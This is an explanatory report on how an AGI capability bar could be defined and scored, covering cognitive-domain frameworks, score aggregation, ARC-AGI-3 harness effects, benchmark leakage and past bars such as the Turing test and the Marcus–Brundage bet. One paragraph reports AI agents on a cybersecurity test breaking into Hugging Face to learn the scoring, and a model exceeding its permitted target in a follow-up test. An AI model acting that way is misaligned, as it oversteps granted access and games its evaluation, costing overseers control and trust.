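| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
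| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, two of them because it could not process images or audio. Gaining some ability in both accounted for a third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored zero in only one domain, long-term memory storage. This is the ability to retain new information, such as yesterday's conversation or a balance sheet format agreed earlier in the week. Both models could quickly retrieve facts they had learned in training, but they made things up often enough to get no credit for accuracy, which is worth four of the ten points for retrieval.

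Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same weight to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Their table shows that the choice of weights affects how much GPT-5 improves on GPT-4, which was released two years earlier. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97% and GPT-4 would score 60%. If only the two long-term memory domains and speed counted, both models would score 23%.

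The 100% threshold represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. Most graduates would presumably fall short somewhere. The scores also involve judgement, because the scheme consists of task descriptions and examples that testers apply for themselves. This lets them replace a question that has leaked onto the internet, but two careful testers might reach different totals and disagree about whether a system close to the threshold has met it.

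Burnell and colleagues object that earlier schemes, including this one, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own framework, from Google DeepMind in March 2026, divides cognition differently. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, writing and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
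- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Both lists come from research on the human mind, but different systems would do well on them. General knowledge is a domain on the 2025 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, but only one part of memory on the 2026 list by Burnell and colleagues. Understanding what other people think and feel is mostly covered by a part of reasoning worth two points in a hundred on the 2025 list, while social cognition is one of ten faculties on the 2026 list. Speed is a domain on the 2025 list, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

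The 2026 framework sets out a three-stage test procedure. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The questions should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. In the other two stages, testers compare the system with a sample of adults, as described in the previous section, separately for each faculty.

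Reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms solves a problem with averaging raw marks. Suppose adults average 90 on an attention test, with a standard deviation of 5, and 40 on a reasoning test, with a standard deviation of 15. A system that scores 70 on both is worse than almost everyone at attention (four standard deviations below average) and better than about 98% of people at reasoning (two above), though its equal raw marks make it look even.

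Burnell and colleagues present the ten percentages as a profile rather than combining them into one number. They still have to combine the tasks within each faculty, but they leave the method open. So far they have described only hypothetical systems, partly because good tests don't yet exist for much of the list. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

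None of these three schemes has an official rating for the models of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% figure is out of date as a measure of the best AI. In their October 2025 paper, they called a score of 100% unlikely within the next year, but the page has no newer score to check that prediction against.

The consultancy Forrester has rated GPT-6 Astra as "competent AGI" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. This is the lowest stage of the firm's own four-stage scheme and is different from the Competent level in DeepMind's table. Forrester describes AI at this stage as effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Forrester also says that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over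 months. If that is right, Astra would still lose points for long-term memory storage.

### Combining uneven scores

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities compared with a person's. It makes the rule for combining scores matter much more than it would for a system with similar results everywhere. For example, if two systems are tested in ten domains, one might score 80 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, while the other scores 72 in all ten.

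| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72 | 72 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 72 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 72 |
| Domains with at least 75 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The last row uses a "most tasks" rule with an invented pass mark of 75. The uneven system looks far better under this rule, although the even one does better on both the geometric mean and the lowest score.

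Each rule suits a different meaning of "general". The arithmetic mean suits someone who wants to know how well a system does on a typical task, when tasks arrive in the proportions the weights describe. It lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another, which is reasonable if a user can give the system only the work it does well and send the rest elsewhere.

The number of domains in which a system exceeds a pass mark is close to what Morris and colleagues and several company definitions mean by "most", but it doesn't measure how badly the system fails in the remaining domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Most office workers would never notice that a system lacked musical rhythm, but they would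 notice every day if it couldn't remember the day before.

The geometric mean is more suitable when a piece of work needs many abilities together. Treat the scores as percentage chances of success, and suppose that a task needs all ten abilities and that failures are independent. The even system then succeeds about 4% of the time and the uneven system never does. For a task that needs only the nine good abilities, the uneven system succeeds 13% of the time and the even system 5%. (Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the difference.)

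However, the geometric mean is too sensitive to small changes near zero. If the uneven system answered just enough questions to score 1 in its worst domain, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 52. A lucky guess could therefore raise the mean more than years of improvement in the other nine domains.

Taking the lowest score fits the most demanding meaning of matching human general ability, that there is no area where people can do something the system can't. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a particularly strict form of this rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, planning and tool use, and a system's score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in it. A system that scored 90 on 19 sets of reasoning tests and 20 on one more would have a reasoning score of 20. To reach a given level, a system must pass the threshold in every family and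 still pass after controlled changes to the tests.

One of Majumdar's theorems gives a reason for such a strict standard. If a system has to do well on average whatever mix of tasks it meets, its guaranteed score is its score on its worst task, because the mix might consist entirely of that task. But Majumdar rejects worst-case scoring as a definition of AGI. Adding tasks can lower the worst score but never raise it, so an opponent could make any system, or any person, fail by adding a task they can't do.

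Measurement error also pulls down the lowest score. If each of the even system's ten results has a measurement error with a standard deviation of five points, the lowest will average about 64 instead of 72. Adding more domains would lower that average further, even if the system's ability stayed the same.

As a compromise, Majumdar proposes reporting the score a system reaches on a stated share of tasks. At a share of 90%, the uneven system gets 80 and the even system 72. At 95%, the uneven system gets 0, because the one task it fails is a tenth of the list. The rule allows for some weakness without letting strengths cancel it out, but the verdict can depend heavily on the share the tester picks.

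Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme caps each domain at ten points, so superhuman mathematics can't compensate for poor memory, and a system scores 100% only with full marks in every domain. At that threshold, taking the arithmetic mean is exactly as strict as taking the lowest score. Below it, the choice of rule affects how scores are interpreted. The geometric mean or the lowest score would have given both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a 0, which would have hidden a great deal of real progress.

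GPT-5's total score of 57% doesn't mean that it could do 57% of what an educated adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits a stricter rule better than an average. They warn that a system that scored 90% but couldn't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten results alongside the total.

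People's abilities are uneven too, and we usually still call someone intelligent if they are bad at one subject. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests a reason to treat AI differently. Competent adults notice their weaknesses and compensate for them, as when a student who procrastinates gets a D on a midterm and then works harder. The paper argues that current AI systems have trouble with this kind of self-monitoring. If so, a low score in one domain may harm an AI system's work more than it would a person's, and an arithmetic mean would overstate the AI's ability.

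Scores by domain can also hide unevenness inside each domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 legal questions right. One fails only on tax law, so a user can send the tax questions to somebody else. The other fails on 20 questions with nothing obvious in common, so the user may have to check all 100 answers. Both systems get the same score for law, so no rule for combining domain scores can reflect this difference.

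### Do human categories fit machines?

Both ten-part lists assume that categories developed for people are also useful for describing AI. Those categories came from factor analysis of how abilities vary among people, who all have the same kind of brain. A serious objection is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, whereas a person who had never been able to store memories could not have learned mathematics.

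Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an AGI benchmark might include tests based on psychological theories of intelligence, but only after researchers had checked that the tests were suitable for computers. They warned that many such tests may not measure in a machine what they measure in a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend using categories based on human abilities, arguing that people are "the only existing example of general intelligence". They also think that scoring each ability separately reveals workarounds that broader tests don't show. For example, a model with a very large working memory can appear to remember a project by rereading all of it each time it answers a question. They think this substitute for long-term memory uses a lot of computation and eventually fails on work lasting days or weeks.

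Burnell and colleagues would instead measure what a system achieves, regardless of how it does so. They point out that "short-term" and "long-term" memory are names for mechanisms in the human brain, and that an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to them. They would therefore test how well a system keeps track of information over time. If a system could do this for months using a huge working memory, they would give it full credit, while Hendrycks and colleagues might still regard the method as a workaround.

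The approach of Burnell and colleagues seems better for a human-level bar, since the question is whether the system can do what people do. It also deals with abilities that have no human equivalent. For example, today's models take in text directly, without seeing it, and Burnell and colleagues ask only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They accept that AI will develop other abilities outside their list, and that some human abilities may turn out to be irrelevant to machines. A tester could still check whether AI matches people on the human list.

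The objection is stronger when a tester draws conclusions about tasks that were not on the test. Such conclusions are less reliable for a machine than for a person, and Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

Researchers could begin by giving many AI systems two quite different tests of the same faculty. If the systems that did well on one usually did well on the other, even among systems of similar overall strength, that would give some support to treating the faculty as a single category. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which AI systems' abilities rose closely with the amount of computing used to train them. If that pattern holds, systems trained with more computing would tend to do better on almost any pair of tests, whether or not the two measured the same thing, which is why the comparison should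 be among systems of similar strength.

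## How far does a score depend on the way the test is run?

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two main scores on its puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3, for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% in one run and 99.9% in the other, on the same private games. The main difference was the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Astra would have failed a 90% bar with one harness and passed it with the other.

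### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes a test made up of 135 small games. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but is not told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by experimenting. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from elsewhere would be little help.

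For each level of a game, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took (a) with the number a typical successful person took (h):

level score = (h / a)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the system takes 20, it scores 25% for that level. It scores zero for any level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. The final score is the average across games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model's reasoning between moves doesn't lower its score, however long it is.

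To find h, ARC Prize invited nearly 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and gave them one attempt at each game. About ten people tried most games, and h is the median among those who completed the level. Because h leaves out people who got stuck, it is a higher standard than the average visitor's performance. People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, according to the results ARC Prize released with *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

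OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so even Astra's lower result may be above the average person's. However, the two figures come from different sets of games.

In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and 52% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But that run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

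### One model, two harnesses

In the standard harness, a model responds to each new screen with an action and any notes it chooses to write. The harness carries this response forward to the next turn, but not the private reasoning behind it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its actions and some brief notes. Once this history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it.

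OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's second harness, the "provider adapter", did the same two things for Astra. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for reasoning effort:

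| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. When the effort setting is the same, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort.

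ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve each game but has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do. On this reading, 62.7% measures the model, and the increase to 99.9% depends on software that OpenAI designed to suit it.

OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use the system. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, largely accepts this. The Decoder reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to all the developer's customers and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He sees "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but finds it acceptable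 if they report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI's reading seems better for a bar meant to show whether AI has matched people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to start again from brief notes after every move. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, and mixing results from the two setups is misleading. OpenAI did this in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which put Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

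The harness can also change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, scores 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but the scores beside it for other leading models are adapter scores.

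### Tools built for the test

Chollet's condition that nobody should have developed the settings for ARC-AGI-3 is important, because a purpose-built harness can do much of the work. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the public games, where it had scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. (The team reran the games with low scores at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, so the harness doesn't account for all of the increase.)

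Such a gain may not carry over to other games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to search its record of the game. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The model could therefore play at least one such game with the right tools, but its score on the other game is a reason to doubt that the tools gave it a general ability to learn new games.

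ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. Astra wrote map readers, search programs and planners, including a separate program to track moving guards in a maze. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. A bar could reasonably allow tools if the question is what AI can do, but then the human score should come from people who had tools too.

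### Clearing the bar without a claim of AGI

Before Astra came out, ARC Prize defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching or exceeding people's action efficiency on private games the system had not seen before. It now writes that "Astra clears this bar", but still warns that saturating the games is not proof of AGI, because they have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of the real world.

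When ARC Prize published its human results earlier in 2026, it pointed to the gap between people and AI and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." This is consistent with its later caution. If AGI must be able to learn new games as efficiently as people, ARC-AGI-3 could show that a system isn't AGI. But a fixed capability bar is supposed to confirm that a system is AGI, and ARC-AGI-3 could never do that, because a system that learns new games that efficiently may still lack other abilities.

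### Budgets, retries and faulty tests

A spending limit can determine whether a test produces a complete score. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but the twelve Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so enforcing the cap would have left no complete score. Spending more didn't reliably help Astra. With the standard harness, its cheapest run, at about $26,000, was its best, perhaps because better reasoning saved it many wasted turns. Extra computing clearly helped an older model, OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The 85% threshold that ARC Prize used for its grand prize falls between those scores.

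Allowing several attempts has a similar effect. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It would fail a 90% bar under the first rule and pass under the second. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, four of them would have solved about 96%:

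1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 0.96

The real figure is far lower because Sol repeatedly failed some tasks. Four attempts also help in practice only if someone can tell which one worked.

Questions that leak into an AI system's training data can raise its score without making it more able. Suppose a system can solve 60% of new questions, but a quarter of the test has leaked and it gets all of that quarter right. Its score is then

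0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70

and it passes a 65% bar that it should have failed. ARC Prize demonstrated an extreme version by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games simply by replaying moves that people had made.

The effect of leakage on real scores is harder to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those flaws before, so it built a second version using flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on the new version, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may be due to leakage, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

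Keeping the questions private reduces the risk that a model has been trained for the test, but does not remove it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number code, though the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. A developer may also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, which prepares a model for a private test even if none of the questions leak.

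Wrong answer keys usually lower the scores of the best systems. The best-known case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which AI developers relied on for years. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors. If the official answer were wrong on all of those, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. That system would fail a 95% bar, but one that had memorised the answer key could pass.

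Finally, a system may attack the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. These figures don't show how many points a model would gain by breaking the rules. A scoring rule can limit the gain from a loophole. ARC Prize, for example, caps the credit for each level of ARC-AGI-3 just above the human score. Without the cap, a system that used a loophole to finish a 20-action level in two actions would get 10,000% for that level.

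### The same model on five tests

Two testers who agreed on all these conditions could still choose different tests. Three more of OpenAI's figures fall between Astra's high score in mathematics and its low one in office automation:

| Test | Kind of task | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | computer work by AI agents | 59.3% |
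| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | office automation | 41.4% |

If the bar for AGI were 70%, AI would have cleared it in September on either of the first two tests, but not on any of the other three. The best model also changes with the test. Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, with 65.0%, but trails it on FrontierMath (87.8%) and AutomationBench (31.4%).

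These percentages don't show where Astra is closest to people. Most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so even a much weaker result would be far above the median adult. OpenAI's table has no human scores, so it doesn't show whether someone who does office work every day would beat 41.4% on AutomationBench. The scoring rules also differ. The OSWorld figure gives credit for partly finished tasks and covers only tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which favours models with more runs to choose from.

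### Writing down the conditions

For two honest testers to reach the same answer, the bar has to settle these matters before anyone sees a result:

- **The system.** The bar should name the exact version and effort setting. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof can't count as Astra's result.
- **The harness.** A fixed harness may suit today's models and handicap later ones. The bar could adopt Chollet's rule instead and allow any general-purpose setting that every customer can use.
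- **The limits.** These include money, time, tools, the number of attempts, and whether the best attempt or the average counts.
- **The questions.** They should be private, and the tester should name the exact set. ARC Prize's paper describes its public games as easier than the private ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder.
- **Errors and cheating.** Someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide which faulty questions to remove, and the rules should say what happens to a run in which the system broke out of the test.
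- **The human score.** People should work under the same conditions, and the definition should stay put. In April 2026, a month after launch, ARC Prize changed the ARC-AGI-3 baseline from the second-best player to the median. It put the effect at only half a percentage point.
- **The official record.** Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

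The scoring rule also needs to be specified exactly, including the order of operations. According to the text of ARC Prize's paper, a level can score at most 115%, but the formula limits the ratio of human to system actions (h/a) to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. Suppose a system reaches the limit on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes a quarter more actions than people on the last. It scores 98% according to the text and 100% according to the formula. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so a second tester could avoid the problem by running it.

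Luck is harder to remove. ARC Prize reports a single run at each setting, so chance may partly explain why Astra's standard-harness score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Scores also vary with the choice of questions. Suppose a system completes 60% of all possible games perfectly and fails the rest. If two testers each gave it a different random set of 55 games, their scores would typically differ by seven or eight points, and they would disagree about half the time on whether it had passed a 60% bar. A bar can allow for this variation by requiring several runs on fresh questions and a margin above the threshold, and by permitting "too close to call" as a result.

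## What has happened to bars that were fixed in advance?

AI systems have passed several famous tests of machine intelligence, but none of these results settled whether AI had reached human-level general ability. Some tests had no agreed pass mark, and the designers of others never promised that a pass would count. One bar, in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, affected billions of dollars, and the companies dropped it before anyone had to apply it.

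### Conversation and chess

Alan Turing proposed the oldest of these tests in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He didn't offer this as a pass mark, and researchers still haven't agreed on one, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a guide to proposed tests. The guide adds that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, sometimes convinced people that it was human. The result of a lenient version of the test therefore depends as much on the judges as on the machine.

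OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, and the news media hardly noticed, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

By then the forecaster Matthew Barnett had written a much stricter version for Metaculus, a forecasting website, to replace a definition of AGI that he considered out of date. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and the human participants must all be experts on how current AI fails and must all try to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

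To pass, the AI needs half the judges to rank it above at least one of the five human participants. If it were indistinguishable from them, about 83% of judges would do so, since it would come last only one time in six. The 50% threshold therefore lets a system pass even if experts can often, but not always, pick it out. Barnett's question resolves when someone publishes a credible report of such a test. This makes the result easy to verify, but the resolution date could fall long after AI was first able to pass, because someone has to recruit experts willing to talk for two hours.

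Chess never had a formal bar of this kind, so there was no written definition to retract when a computer beat the world champion. According to Scientific American, people treated chess as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence afterwards.

### Puzzles and mathematics

François Chollet designed his first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure intelligence, which he defined in 2019 as the ability to learn efficiently something that nobody has taught you. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern, and the player must infer the rule and apply it to a new case. Children can solve such puzzles, according to Huxiu, but after five years of prize money the best score at the end of 2024 was only just over half. That figure must leave out OpenAI's o3, which passed the grand-prize threshold of 85% that December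 using far more computing power than the prize rules allowed.

ARC Prize said that passing the test did not amount to AGI, because o3 still failed at some very easy tasks. It also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on a harder successor in the same format. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, reasoning models like o3 at first scored in single digits. ARC-AGI-3, which uses puzzle games, followed in 2026.

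The change was faster in mathematics. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, which had 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved three of 48 problems (6.3%), and most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

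Forecasters did not expect this. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 57% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 60% and 80%, and a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revised set of 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% means solving 40 of the other 41. If Epoch only removed problems, and Astra would have failed all seven of the missing ones, its score on the original 48 would be 83%. That would still be a large improvement, but it would change the winner of a bet with a 90% threshold. Under the Manifold market's rules, an updated version from Epoch would count if it was of comparable difficulty.

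OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. The difference isn't statistically significant, but cheating would produce one in the opposite direction. Astra failed only one problem in the revised set, so it must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch had kept from OpenAI.

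A correct answer doesn't always show the ability the problem was meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that every earlier model had failed to solve, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" Tier 4, and its launch post quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calling this the end of one era and the start of another. Epoch had already begun a successor made up of problems that no human has solved, which it describes on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems. This is a sensible way to keep measuring progress in mathematics, but the human score on such a test is zero by construction, so it can't show when AI matches people.

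### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage came closer to writing a real bar for general ability. Marcus is a prominent sceptic of generative AI, while Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on ten tasks and agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks, in shortened form, fall into three groups:

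- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same with a new novel; write an engaging short biography or obituary without making anything up; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- **The most capable people:** write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar; make a Nobel-standard scientific discovery; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

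A system that completed every task in the first two groups would have completed six, so it would still need two from the last group. Very few people could do even one of those. A reader commented under the post that the book, screenplay and discovery tasks go well beyond AGI and verge on superintelligence. That seems right if AGI means matching the median adult, in which case the bar is better for confirming that AI has reached general ability than for showing when it did.

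The rules address several problems that other bars leave open. Different systems may do different tasks, as long as they aren't ten completely separate systems, and each task has a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task counts if AI could do it within those limits, even if no company has tried. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the result and can take months to do so. These rules avoid the delay built into Barnett's question, but they give the judges a good deal of discretion, especially about what is good enough for a Pulitzer.

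Marcus and Brundage have also clarified the bar since they announced it. The obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it to proofs that rely on theorems already in computer-readable libraries, or close to them, and proposed a test that requires success on all of 20 papers. Each amendment technically creates a new bar, but both sides of the bet accepted the changes, which is a better safeguard than letting the side that stands to gain decide them.

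Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would normally need to be at least 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth making. However, both men have promised to donate their money whatever happens, so the result only determines who chooses the charities. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* were much less confident than Brundage, giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

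*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the day OpenAI released Astra, said that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as Marcus knew. This probably understates what AI could do under the rules of the bet. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it could do the video game task, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and have no words or story. OpenAI also used Astra to convert a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into a form that a computer could check. The mathematics task requires the same skill, but for 20 proofs instead of one.

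The Navier–Stokes proof might count as the scientific discovery. It came from a stronger internal model, not Astra, but the bet allows more than one system. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether the proof meets that standard anyway.

### Older tests that nobody has run

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. The AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

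The evidence for Astra comes mainly from recent benchmarks, including a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The older proposals involve different tasks, and a high score in mathematics can't substitute for any of them. In the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. In others, a robot has to study as a student or a machine has to do people's jobs.

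Most such proposals would need more work before anyone could use them as bars. The coffee test, as usually stated, doesn't specify how many homes the machine must visit, how long it has or how often it may fail. A company and a critic could therefore disagree about whether the same robot had passed, with the company citing one successful cup and the critic citing one kitchen where the robot couldn't find the mugs.

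### The AGI clause

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made money depend on a capability bar. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI said that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements. OpenAI's Charter referred to outperforming humans at most work, but it didn't specify how to test for this.

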